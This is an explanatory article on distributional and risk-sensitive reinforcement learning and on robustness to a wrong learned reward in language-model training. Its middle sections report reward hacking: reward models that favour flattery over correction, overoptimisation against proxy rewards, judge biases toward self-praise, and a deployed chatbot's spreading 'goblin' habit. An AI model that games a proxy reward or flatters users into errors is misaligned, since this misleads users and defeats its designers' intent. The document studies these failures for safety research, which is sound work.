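# Return distributions, risk aversion and robustness to a wrong reward in reinforcement learning

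## What can be uncertain when a policy is trained on a learned reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the results of its actions and making the actions that led to high scores more likely. Developers use it to turn language models that already write fluent text into useful assistants. Since nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open question, they often train a second model to produce the score.

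When a system is trained on a learned reward, two things can be uncertain. The same policy (the rule by which the system picks its actions) can do well on one run and badly on the next, and the learned reward can be wrong. Distributional and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning deal with variation between runs. Robust Markov decision processes deal with uncertainty about the reward by choosing a policy against a set of possible rewards. These methods share much of their mathematics, and people often confuse them.

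### States, actions and return

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution, a reward for each step and a table of transition probabilities. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state.

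The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinking the later ones:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The starting state, the transitions and the policy's choices may all involve chance, so the return can vary between runs even when the policy and reward function are fixed. The return distribution describes how likely the different returns are. Standard reinforcement learning maximises only the mean of this distribution.

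There is another way to write the mean. Let the occupancy measure μ(s, a) be the probability that the policy takes action a in state s at the first step, plus γ times that probability at the second step, plus γ² times it at the third, and so on. It counts, with discounting, how much time the policy spends at each pair of state and action. Then

mean return = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a),

where the sum runs over all pairs and r(s, a) is the average immediate reward at the pair. Suppose now that a policy trains on one reward, r̂, while its designers care about another, r. Because the formula is linear in the reward, the gap between the mean return the policy appears to earn and the one it really earns is Σ μ(s, a) (r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)). An error at a pair the policy never visits costs nothing. But training changes μ. It pushes the policy towards pairs where r̂ is high, and some of those are pairs where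 r̂ is too high.

### From comparisons to a training objective

Training from human feedback starts with raters. Each sees a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, typically a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number, so that its scores account for the raters' choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

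P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

If two responses have equal scores, each is equally likely to win. If y scores one point higher, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, about 95%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so the comparisons determine the scores on a prompt only up to an added constant, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

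In the next stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training maximises

mean of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses the new policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies agree, and the coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. The penalty is meant to keep the policy from exploiting the reward and its language from degrading.

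*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the exact solution to this problem. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). When β is 0.5, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds against its rival by about 7.4. When β is 5, the factor is only 1.2. The formula doesn't account for how reliable a score is, so a score based on thousands of similar comparisons has the same effect on the policy as an equal score that is effectively a guess.

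### Outcome randomness and uncertainty about the reward

Statisticians separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing what the process is. According to *SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021), epistemic uncertainty in reinforcement learning vanishes as the learner finds out more about the decision process, while aleatoric uncertainty persists even after the learner has estimated the process correctly.

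Chance within a decision process and ignorance about which process is real produce different distributions, but both are measured in units of return, which causes much of the confusion between them. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) compares the two. A sample from the return distribution is the return from one run of the policy in a fixed decision process. To sample from what the paper calls the value distribution, one picks a process that the data still allow and averages the policy's return over many runs in it. Averaging removes the chance within each process, so the remaining spread comes from ignorance about which process is real.

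Luis and colleagues apply this to unknown transition probabilities and assume a known reward. When a policy is trained on a learned reward, the reward is the unknown part instead. If one reward function scores a thousand runs, the width of the histogram of returns shows the outcome randomness. Scoring the same runs with a different reward function that fits the human comparisons equally well gives a different histogram. Uncertainty about the reward is uncertainty about which histogram is right. A million more runs would make each histogram smoother but wouldn't help us choose between them.

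An ordinary reward model gives no sign of this problem, because it outputs only one number per response. Hahami and colleagues stress that a scalar reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry model provides no measure of its own uncertainty. A developer who wants one has to add it, for instance by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree.

### Where chance enters a language model's run

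Text generation is a Markov decision process with an unusually simple environment. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, and the action as the next token. The transition appends that token to the text, with no chance involved. *Hista and Numca* (2026) adds the usual treatment of reward, in which the discount factor is 1 and the only non-zero reward arrives when the response ends. One can then treat the whole response as a single action and its score as the return, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. For a given prompt, the occupancy measure then amounts to the probability of each complete response.

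So when a scalar reward model does the scoring, the return can vary for only two reasons: a different prompt came up, or the policy sampled different tokens. Fix the prompt and make the policy always choose its likeliest token, and the return distribution shrinks to one point. It does so whether the reward model is excellent or terrible. (Hosted models blur this slightly. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, list batching and numerical precision among the things that can shift token probabilities for the same prompt.)

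Transitions become random again when the model interacts with a person or a tool. In a conversation over several turns, the next state includes the other person's reply, so *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training agents, treats the transitions there as non-deterministic. Hydari and Iqbal name live databases, webpages, clock time and programming interfaces as sources of variation outside the model, so an agent can send the same query twice and receive different results. Fixing the random seed makes the token sampling repeatable, provided the rest of the computation stays the same, but it cannot keep a webpage from changing. For an assistant that looks up orders and issues refunds, much of the variation in the return distribution may come from the order database and the customer.

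That makes risk measures, which turn a distribution of returns into one number, more relevant in agent tasks than in single answers, but it doesn't affect whether the final score is right.

### When the reward is wrong

The proxy reward is the reward that training maximises, and the true reward is the one the designers would want it to maximise. Some differences between them are harmless: multiplying every reward by the same positive number or, in the discounted setting, adding a constant to every step does not change the ranking of policies by mean return. A misspecified reward is a proxy that differs from the true reward in ways that affect which policy is best.

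Flattery is a plausible source of such differences. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each one, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When they picked the highest-scoring of N sampled responses, agreement with the user's error increased with N on those questions and decreased on the others.

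More data of the same kind would not necessarily remove this bias. Their theory assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons, and the bias remains because the raters' own preferences contain it. Uncertainty about the reward can in principle be reduced, but doing so may require a different source of information.

How often reward models overrate flattery is debatable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three public preference datasets and found that the preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average than the rejected ones, with many ties. The largest margins were often on prompts where agreeing was right. It is realistic to assume that a reward model overrates flattery on some prompts, but these datasets do not support the stronger claim that it does so on all of them.

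### The proxy-and-gold experiment

The standard measurement of what happens when a policy is optimised against a learned reward comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings cost too much to collect at every stage of training, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers used 90% of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by sampling n responses and keeping the one the proxy scored highest, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

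The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, which is the pattern known as overoptimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best of n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here β is a fitted constant, not the penalty coefficient. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

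In their analysis, if the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise, either bounded or normally distributed, and the gold score were itself normal, then selecting for a high proxy score would always raise the gold score, though by less than the proxy score rises. The observed fall in the gold score therefore requires noise that breaks those assumptions, or more systematic errors.

In this setting, the KL penalty lowered neither the height of the gold curve nor the distance at which it peaked, and it affected the gold score much as stopping training early would. The researchers set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs, though they warned that the finding might be sensitive to their training settings. The experiment is also limited because its gold standard is itself a reward model, so the curves only show one model's scores diverging from another's.

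*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later examined the role of the amount of data, which the earlier work had left open. It used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. Doubling the dataset therefore justifies only about 0.7 extra units of KL divergence, and a policy that moves further than its data support risks overoptimisation. The basic pattern has also reappeared with current methods. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training against judges biased towards certain wording or towards self-praise raised the proxy reward while the clean reward fell or levelled off. The two rewards did not diverge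 in this way in two other settings, perhaps because the model too rarely produced the behaviour that the bias rewarded.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) documents a case from a deployed system, explaining why ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often in its metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality that produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

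The cause was a reward signal meant to encourage that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets staff audited, the signal scored responses that mentioned the creatures higher than responses to the same task that didn't. Training applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. The data for later fine-tuning then included some of the model's own outputs that mentioned creatures, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March and removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 had already started training.

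*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts the episode as reward hacking, which it defines as behaviour that scores highly on a proxy and that nobody intended. Goblins are fairly harmless, but the case is useful because the fault was a consistent bias in the score. Averaging over more runs would have measured that bias more precisely without removing it.

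### An example with three options

A made-up example separates the two problems, and later sections apply each method to it. An assistant can respond to a user in three ways. It can give a plain answer, which is worth 5. It can call a tool, which works with probability 0.6 and is worth 10 if it works and 0 if it fails. Or it can flatter the user. The learned reward, H1, scores flattery at 8, while H2, a rival hypothesis about what the designers want, scores it at −10. H1 and H2 assign the same values to the other two options.

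| Option | Return under H1 (the learned reward) | Return under H2 | Varies between runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 5 | 5 | No |
| Tool call | 10 or 0, mean 6 | 10 or 0, mean 6 | Yes |
| Flattering answer | 8 | −10 | No |

Only the tool call has a random outcome, and the reward is uncertain only for the flattering answer. Under H1, the flattering answer's return distribution is a single point at 8. This is the highest mean of the three options, so a policy that maximises the learned mean picks it. If H2 is true, the flattering answer scores 16 points less on average than the tool call. H2 does not have to be likely for flattery to be the worse choice. If H2 has probability p, flattery's mean return is 8 − 18p, which is below the tool call's 6 when p exceeds 1/9.

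## What does distributional reinforcement learning learn, and what does it leave out?

Most reinforcement learning methods estimate the mean return that follows each action. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole return distribution from the same experience and reward. Researchers had studied return distributions since the 1970s, mostly for special purposes such as limiting risk. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) argued that agents should learn these distributions routinely, and its game-playing agent, C51, started the current line of work.

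### The distributional Bellman equation

Let Q(s, a) be the mean return after action a in state s, when the policy picks every later action. Bellman's equation relates it to the next state s′ and next action a′:

Q(s, a) = mean of [r + γQ(s′, a′)]

The distributional version drops the averaging. Write Z(s, a) for the return itself, a random quantity whose mean is Q(s, a). Then

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as r + γZ(s′, a′).

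The two sides need not be equal on any particular run. They only have to produce each value equally often.

Algorithms turn this equation into an update, or backup, by putting the current estimate for the next state on the right-hand side and taking the result as the new estimate for the left. Bellemare's lecture slides, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, break a backup into scaling, shifting and mixing. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for querying a database, and γ is 0.9. With probability 0.6 the query works, and the return from the next state is certain to be 10. With probability 0.4 it fails, and the return from there is 5 or 0 with equal probability.

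| Return from the next state | Probability | Scaled by 0.9 | Shifted by −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −1 |

Mixing the rows by their probabilities gives a return of 8 with probability 0.6, 3.5 with probability 0.2, and −1 with probability 0.2. The mean of this new distribution is 5.3, the same as an ordinary backup would give. The distribution also shows that one query in five ends in a loss.

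### Fixed bins and learned quantiles

Exact backups soon become unmanageable because the number of possible returns can grow with each one. If a state has four possible successors, each with m possible returns, one backup can produce 4m different returns, and the next can produce even more, so practical algorithms need a fixed-size representation of the return distribution.

C51 uses 51 fixed returns, or atoms. For Atari games they ran from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. The network outputs a probability for each atom, and each recorded transition updates it as follows:

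1. Take the predicted distribution for the next state's best action, meaning the one with the highest mean.
2. Multiply every atom by γ and add the reward.
3. Project the result back onto the grid, by splitting each value's probability between the two nearest atoms, with more going to the closer one. Values beyond the ends of the grid go to the end atoms.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the cross-entropy between this target and its current prediction. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classification, and it is smallest when the predicted probabilities match the target's.

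In the database example, 8 is already an atom. Since 3.5 lies between 3.2 and 3.6, a quarter of its probability goes to 3.2 and three quarters to 3.6. The probability of −1 is split evenly between −1.2 and −0.8. The mean is still 5.3, but the projection spreads the distribution out slightly, and this spreading builds up over repeated backups.

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) fixes the probabilities and has the network learn the returns. Its agent, QR-DQN, outputs N returns, each with probability 1/N. With N = 5, these should converge to the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles, which in the example are −1, 3.5, 8, 8 and 8. With N = 2, they would be the 25th and 75th percentiles, 3.5 and 8, so the output would omit the −1 return. Bellemare's slides list this neglect of the tails as a weakness of quantile methods.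 On Atari, QR-DQN used 200 quantiles, the lowest at the 0.25th percentile.

A percentile of the return can be learned from sampled targets, each of which is a reward plus a discounted return from the next state's predicted distribution. To estimate the 90th percentile, the method raises its estimate by 0.9 of a small step whenever a target lands at or above it, and lowers it by 0.1 of a step whenever a target lands below. These movements cancel when nine in ten targets fall below the estimate. Unlike C51, this method doesn't need a range of returns chosen in advance.

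### Convergence for a fixed policy, and trouble when the policy improves

For a fixed policy, repeated backups converge to the true return distribution. Bellemare and colleagues proved this using the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form lines up two distributions percentile by percentile and averages the gaps. Each backup multiplies the largest distance between the estimated and true distributions, across all state-action pairs, by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, fifty backups leave at most about 0.5% of the initial error.

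Whether scaling returns down brings their distributions closer together depends on the distance used. If one return is always 0 and another is always 1, scaling both by 0.9 reduces the Wasserstein distance between them from 1 to 0.9. Total variation stays at its maximum because it compares only how much probability each outcome has, and the KL divergence doesn't shrink either.

Projecting the result of a backup onto a fixed format could break the contraction. Dabney and colleagues proved that a backup followed by their quantile projection still contracts by a factor of γ, where distance is the largest gap between two distributions at any percentile. For fixed atoms, the theory uses the Cramér distance, which adds up squared differences between cumulative probabilities. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gave convergence results for learning from sampled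 transitions, which the original C51 work lacked.

When the algorithm also improves the policy as it learns, a small error in the estimated return distribution can become a large one. Suppose a safe action returns 0 and a gamble returns 1.01 or −0.99 with equal chances. The gamble's mean is 0.01, so it is slightly better. If the current estimate puts its outcomes at 0.99 and −1.01, each is off by only 0.02, but the estimated mean is −0.01 and the greedy choice switches to the safe action. After one backup without discounting, the predicted return at the preceding state is exactly 0, which is a distance of 1 from the correct distribution.

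The means of the predicted return distributions converge to the optimal values at the usual rate. But Bellemare and colleagues showed that the optimality backup is not a contraction in any metric between distributions. When two actions tie exactly, some tie-breaking rules make the predicted distribution alternate forever between the two actions' return distributions.

### The agent still acts on the mean

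C51 and QR-DQN learn a distribution of returns and then choose the action with the highest mean, which is still normal practice. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes wide recent adoption of categorical critics. A critic is the network that estimates values for the policy, and a categorical critic's value is the mean of the distribution it predicts. In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the critics learn with C51 or quantiles, but the policy update uses only their means. Acting on a risk measure instead requires deliberately changing the objective.

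In the example with three options, then, a standard distributional agent trained on H1 flatters the user, just as an ordinary one does.

### What the distribution buys

Early support for distributional learning came from its scores on 57 Atari games, compared with those of the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns mean returns. The scores are percentages of a human player's score, taken from each agent's best evaluation during training.

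| Agent | What it learns | Mean over games | Median over games |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Mean return | 228% | 79% |
| C51 | Probabilities of 51 fixed returns | 701% | 178% |
| QR-DQN | 200 quantiles | 915% | 211% |

The median score is a safer guide than the mean, which a single game can distort. Bellemare and colleagues first reported a mean of 1010% for C51, then corrected it to 701% because episodes of one game, Atlantis, had run past the standard 30-minute limit. The results are no longer current benchmarks, but they raised the question of why learning the whole return distribution should help an agent that uses only its mean.

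In many settings, learning the return distribution does not lead to a better policy than learning only the mean. Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, gave a mean-learning algorithm and a distributional one identical experience and asked when their means would stay equal at every step. They proved that this happens when a table stores a separate entry for each state and action, provided the atoms cover all attainable returns. It also happens with linear function approximation if the atoms are evenly spaced, the predicted probabilities sum to one, and the updates follow the gradient of the Cramér distance with respect to cumulative probabilities. Equal means imply equal greedy actions, so in these cases learning the distribution cannot reduce the variance of the value estimates or improve the policy.

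The equality can fail if the updates use gradients with respect to the individual probabilities, or if the model is nonlinear, such as a neural network. When the results differed, the distributional methods did not always do better. On two classic control tasks with linear features, they learned more slowly than DQN's simplified counterpart and also did worse than it when there were few features. When Lyle and colleagues switched to a small neural network, C51 generally did better than DQN. They concluded that the benefit comes mainly from better learning in the network's earlier layers and from the softmax, the function that turns C51's outputs into probabilities.

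### The distribution or the loss?

Unlike DQN, C51 models the return distribution and trains by classification instead of squared error. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) separated these two changes using HL-Gauss, which takes the ordinary single-number target, spreads it over neighbouring bins in a bell curve, and trains with cross-entropy. The researchers choose the width of the curve, so the network never learns how returns vary.

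Across 60 Atari games, HL-Gauss beat both squared error and C51. A network with the same softmax output but a squared-error loss showed no gain, so the cross-entropy loss mattered more than the output format. Most of the advantage disappeared when the network was trained only to evaluate a fixed policy, which suggests that classification helps partly because it handles changing targets better.

Later work mostly agrees. *XQC* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2025) showed that the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the network's outputs never exceeds √2 in size, while the gradient of squared error has no limit. It also measured a much better-conditioned optimisation problem with cross-entropy, meaning that the curvature varies less between directions. Switching the agent to squared error hurt its performance across 55 control tasks, but its critic was C51-style, so the switch removed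 the learned distribution as well as the cross-entropy loss. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) found a categorical loss crucial and suggested that HL-Gauss and C51 would work equally well.

*Start Classifying* (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With this reward and no discounting, the probability of success determines the entire return distribution, so the distribution contains no more information than its mean. Yet replacing a squared-error critic with an HL-Gauss critic raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 15.9% to 18.7%. A critic with two bins, enough to represent the full return distribution, scored 15.5%. The two-bin critic did increase the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, though by less than HL-Gauss did.

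Some evidence still suggests that learning the distribution itself helps. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) concluded that a better-behaved loss could not be the only reason for C51's performance. QR-DQN beat C51 on Atari without cross-entropy, although it also used a newer optimiser than DQN, and Farebrother and colleagues note that this optimiser narrows the gap between DQN and distributional methods. In *FLAG* (2026), a distributional critic scored 0.680 on a simulated running task against 0.576 for a scalar one, with slightly overlapping confidence intervals. *Dual-Flow Reinforcement Learning with State-Aware Exploration* (2026) reports faster learning and higher final returns on two similar tasks. But replacing a distributional critic with a scalar one also changes the loss, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of the two changes.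 For agents that maximise the mean, the loss probably explains most of the practical gain from C51-style critics.

### Faster learning when costs are low or steady

There is also a statistical argument for learning distributions, which Farebrother and colleagues regard as compatible with their results. For an agent that minimises its total cost, *The Benefits of Being Distributional* (2023) proves "small-loss" bounds, which tighten as the lowest achievable mean cost approaches zero. In the worst case they match the standard bounds. *More Benefits of Being Distributional* (2024) replaces the lowest mean cost with the variance of the policy's total cost, which gives strictly tighter bounds. A learner can then do well with less data when its total cost varies little, even if costs are high.

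These results need strong assumptions. For an agent that gathers its own data, the problem must have a low "distributional eluder dimension", which roughly limits how often a model that fits all past data can still be badly wrong about new cases. For learning from a fixed dataset, the variance bound requires the data to cover the policy being compared against. The set of distributions that the learner can represent must also contain the backup of each distribution in it. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this condition is stronger than its counterpart for means. It also cites a contextual bandit algorithm that achieves a variance-dependent bound with a form of least squares and needs to represent only the correct mean, so even this benefit does not always require learning a distribution.

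All of these bounds measure performance by the costs the learner observes, so if those costs are wrong, the bounds guarantee faster progress towards minimizing the wrong quantity.

### A certain 8 for flattery

For a fixed policy and reward function, exact distributional backups converge to the distribution of returns that the policy earns under that reward, provided the returns have bounded moments. Using fixed atoms or quantiles adds approximation error, and the convergence proofs no longer apply with neural networks. Bellemare and colleagues stress that the distribution describes randomness in outcomes, not uncertainty about the environment.

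Suppose C51, with its Atari grid, trains on the three options under H1 until its predictions settle. For the tool call, it correctly predicts 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The plain answer's value of 5 falls between two atoms, so C51 predicts 4.8 and 5.2 with probability 0.5 each. The grid alone causes this spread. For flattery, C51 predicts 8 with certainty and gives no probability to the −10 from H2. Flattery therefore looks like the least risky option, even though it is the only one whose value is really in doubt.

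More training doesn't change this, because every reward comes from the learned reward model. A flattering answer receives a reward of 8 in the training data whichever hypothesis is right, so no method that uses only these data can distinguish between them.

Early on, a network trained on little flattery may spread its probability over many atoms, which can be mistaken for doubt about the reward. As training continues, the prediction narrows to 8 whether H1 or H2 is true.

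Developers could represent uncertainty about the reward in the distribution by scoring each run with H1 or H2 at random, using H2 with probability p. The learned distribution for flattery would then give −10 probability p, but the developers would have to supply H2 and p themselves.

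## What does a risk-sensitive objective protect against?

A standard distributional agent learns how its returns vary but still picks the action with the highest mean return. A risk-sensitive agent maximises a different summary of the return distribution, usually one that gives more weight to low returns.

Risk-sensitive objectives are much older than distributional learning. In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Howard and Matheson (1972) maximised the certain equivalent of the reward, the guaranteed amount a decision-maker would accept in place of the gamble. They assumed constant risk sensitivity, meaning that the decision-maker's attitude to a gamble doesn't change with how much they have already earned. They used value iteration to find the best policy for processes of finite length and policy iteration for processes that never end.

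### Four risk measures

Constant risk sensitivity leads to the entropic risk measure:

entropic risk = (1/λ) · log(mean of exp(λ · return))

A negative λ makes the agent risk-averse and a positive λ makes it risk-seeking. *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (Liang and Luo, 2024) points out that for λ near zero, the entropic risk is roughly the mean plus λ/2 times the variance. In the example with three options, the tool call returns 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 6 and its variance is 24. With λ = −0.1, its entropic risk is 4.77, slightly below the plain answer's 5. With λ = −1, it drops to 0.92, close to the worst-case return of 0.

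A mean-variance objective subtracts the variance directly:

mean − c · variance

This penalises unusually good runs as well as bad ones. With c = 0.3 the tool call scores −1.2, which is worse than a guaranteed return of 0, even though the tool call never returns less than 0.

Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile. At level α it is the smallest x for which P(return ≤ x) is greater than α. If the VaR at level 0.05 is 3, at least 95% of runs return 3 or more. The remaining runs could return 2 or −2,000 without changing the VaR.

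CVaR averages over those bad runs. If returns vary continuously, it is the mean of all returns at or below the VaR. A more general formula also covers returns that take only a few values:

CVaR = maximum over z of [z − (1/α) · mean of max(z − return, 0)]

At α = 1 the CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible return. For the tool call at α = 0.4, the worst 40% of runs are exactly the failures, so the CVaR is 0. The probability of a return of 0 or less is 0.4, which is not greater than 0.4, so the VaR is 10, and the simpler definition wrongly gives the mean of all returns up to 10, which is 6. In the lecture slides *Safe RL*, Petrik (2023) warns against using the simpler definition for discrete returns.

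### Which measures are coherent?

A risk measure is coherent if it meets four conditions, here stated for returns that one wants to be high:

- Monotonicity: if one policy's return is never lower than another's, its score isn't lower either.
- Translation invariance: adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to the score.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every return doubles the score.
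- Concavity: splitting a stake between two gambles scores at least as well as the average of their separate scores, weighted by the split.

| Risk measure | Score of the tool call | Coherent? | Conditions it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | Yes | None |
| Mean-variance, c = 0.05 | 4.8 | No | Monotonicity, homogeneity |
| VaR at 0.4 | 10 | No | Concavity |
| CVaR at 0.4 | 0 | Yes | None |
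| Entropic risk, λ = −0.1 | 4.77 | No | Homogeneity |

VaR can penalise diversification. Suppose two independent bets each lose 10 with probability 0.04 and otherwise return 0. Each has a VaR of 0 at level 0.05. Someone who puts half their stake on each bet loses something with probability 0.078, so the VaR falls to −5, even though losing the full 10 is much less likely.

The problem with the entropic measure is that its ranking of actions can depend on the scale of the reward. With λ = −0.05, the tool call scores 5.39, which is higher than the plain answer's score. Multiplying every reward by 10 reverses that ranking, with 18.1 for the tool call and 50 for the plain answer, but doesn't change the ranking by mean return. A value of λ therefore means little without the scale of the reward, and a reward model's scores, unlike amounts of money, have no natural unit.

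Coherence concerns how a measure handles a given distribution. It doesn't require the returns in that distribution to be correct. (Every coherent measure is also a worst-case mean over a set of altered probabilities, which will matter when we compare risk aversion with robustness.)

### Static and nested risk

An agent can apply a risk measure once, to the return of the whole run, or separately at every step. The first is static risk and the second is nested risk:

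nested CVaR = CVaR(r₀ + CVaR(γr₁ + CVaR(γ²r₂ + …)))

In a nested CVaR, each inner CVaR uses the information available at that step. Suppose an assistant makes two independent tool calls in one run, without discounting, and each call scores 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The total is 20 with probability 0.36, 10 with probability 0.48 and 0 with probability 0.16. At level 0.4, the static CVaR is the average over the worst 40% of runs, which are all the double failures and half of the single successes, so it is 6. The nested CVaR is 0, because the CVaR of each call on its own is 0. With ten calls it would still be 0, although all ten fail in only about one run in 10,000.

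Nested risk is easy to optimise because each step requires only the score of the next state. But according to Petrik, it approximates static risk poorly, is hard to interpret, and can give different scores to policies with identical return distributions. A single lottery that pays 20, 10 or 0 with the probabilities above has a nested CVaR of 6.

### Why the reward so far can matter

Static CVaR is easier to interpret but harder to optimise, because the best policy may depend on the reward already received. Suppose an assistant first receives a reward of 5 with probability 0.6 or 0 with probability 0.4, and then chooses between the plain answer and the tool call.

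| Choice at the second step | Possible totals | Static CVaR at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the plain answer | 10 or 5 | 5 |
| Always the tool call | 15, 10, 5 or 0 | 3 |
| Plain answer after 5, tool call after 0 | 10 or 0 | 6 |
| Tool call after 5, plain answer after 0 | 15 or 5 | 5 |

The best policy gambles on the tool call only after a bad start. In the general formula for CVaR, the best z for this policy is 10, so the policy should minimize the average shortfall below 10. After earning 5, the plain answer brings the total to exactly 10, which leaves no shortfall. After earning 0, the plain answer guarantees a shortfall of 5, while the tool call's average shortfall is 4. So a CVaR objective doesn't make an agent cautious in every situation.

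One solution is to fix z, add the running total to the state and minimise the mean shortfall by ordinary dynamic programming, then repeat for other values of z. The running total can take many values, and Marthe's doctoral thesis, *Risk-Sensitive Planning in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), shows that computation can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Choosing z is also difficult. Approximations with controlled error exist, but Marthe knows of no exact algorithm that finishes in finite time. When the only reward arrives at the end, as in the usual set-up for a language model's answer, the running total stays at zero until then, so the agent has nothing extra to remember.

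The entropic measure avoids the problem because exp(λ · (past + future)) equals exp(λ · past) · exp(λ · future). The factor for past rewards is the same for every available action, so it can't affect the choice. For a run of fixed length without discounting, this gives a Bellman equation:

V(s) = maximum over actions of (1/λ) · log(mean of exp(λ · (r + V(s′))))

With discounting, λ has to be multiplied by γ at each step, so the agent becomes less risk-averse as the run goes on. Marthe proved that, among continuous measures of the return distribution, only the exponential family (which includes the mean as a limiting case) can be optimised exactly by this kind of recursion. Keeping the whole return distribution at every state doesn't make exact optimisation possible for the other measures.

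Dynamic programming assumes that the transition probabilities are known. An agent that has to learn them may need far more experience if its objective is risk-sensitive. Liang and Luo give algorithms that learn return distributions and choose actions by their entropic risk. Their bound on the reward lost during learning grows exponentially with the product of |λ| and the length of the run. They prove that some exponential growth is unavoidable when λ is positive.

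### A popular shortcut that can fail

From 2015, many researchers used a different method for static CVaR, which adds a risk level between 0 and 1 to the state instead of the running total. The method relies on an identity that is correct for a fixed policy. The identity states that the CVaR of a run is the lowest weighted average of the CVaRs from the possible next states, where the weights are altered probabilities and each next state has its own adjusted risk level. To optimise the policy, the algorithm picks the best action for each state and risk level.

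*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that this last step can fail, however finely the algorithm divides the risk levels. In its counterexample, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the agent chooses between a guaranteed 0 and a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The second state always pays 10. At risk level 0.5, choosing the guaranteed 0 gives a CVaR of 0 and choosing the gamble gives −14, so the best achievable value is 0, but the algorithm computes 4.

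The error comes from reversing the order of two operations. The true objective fixes a policy and then finds the weights that give it the lowest value. The algorithm instead chooses the best action for each set of weights and then finds the worst weights, so it assumes the agent can change its action with the weights, which no single policy can do. At the weights that produce the value of 4, the two actions tie, and the algorithm returns the gamble if it breaks the tie the wrong way.

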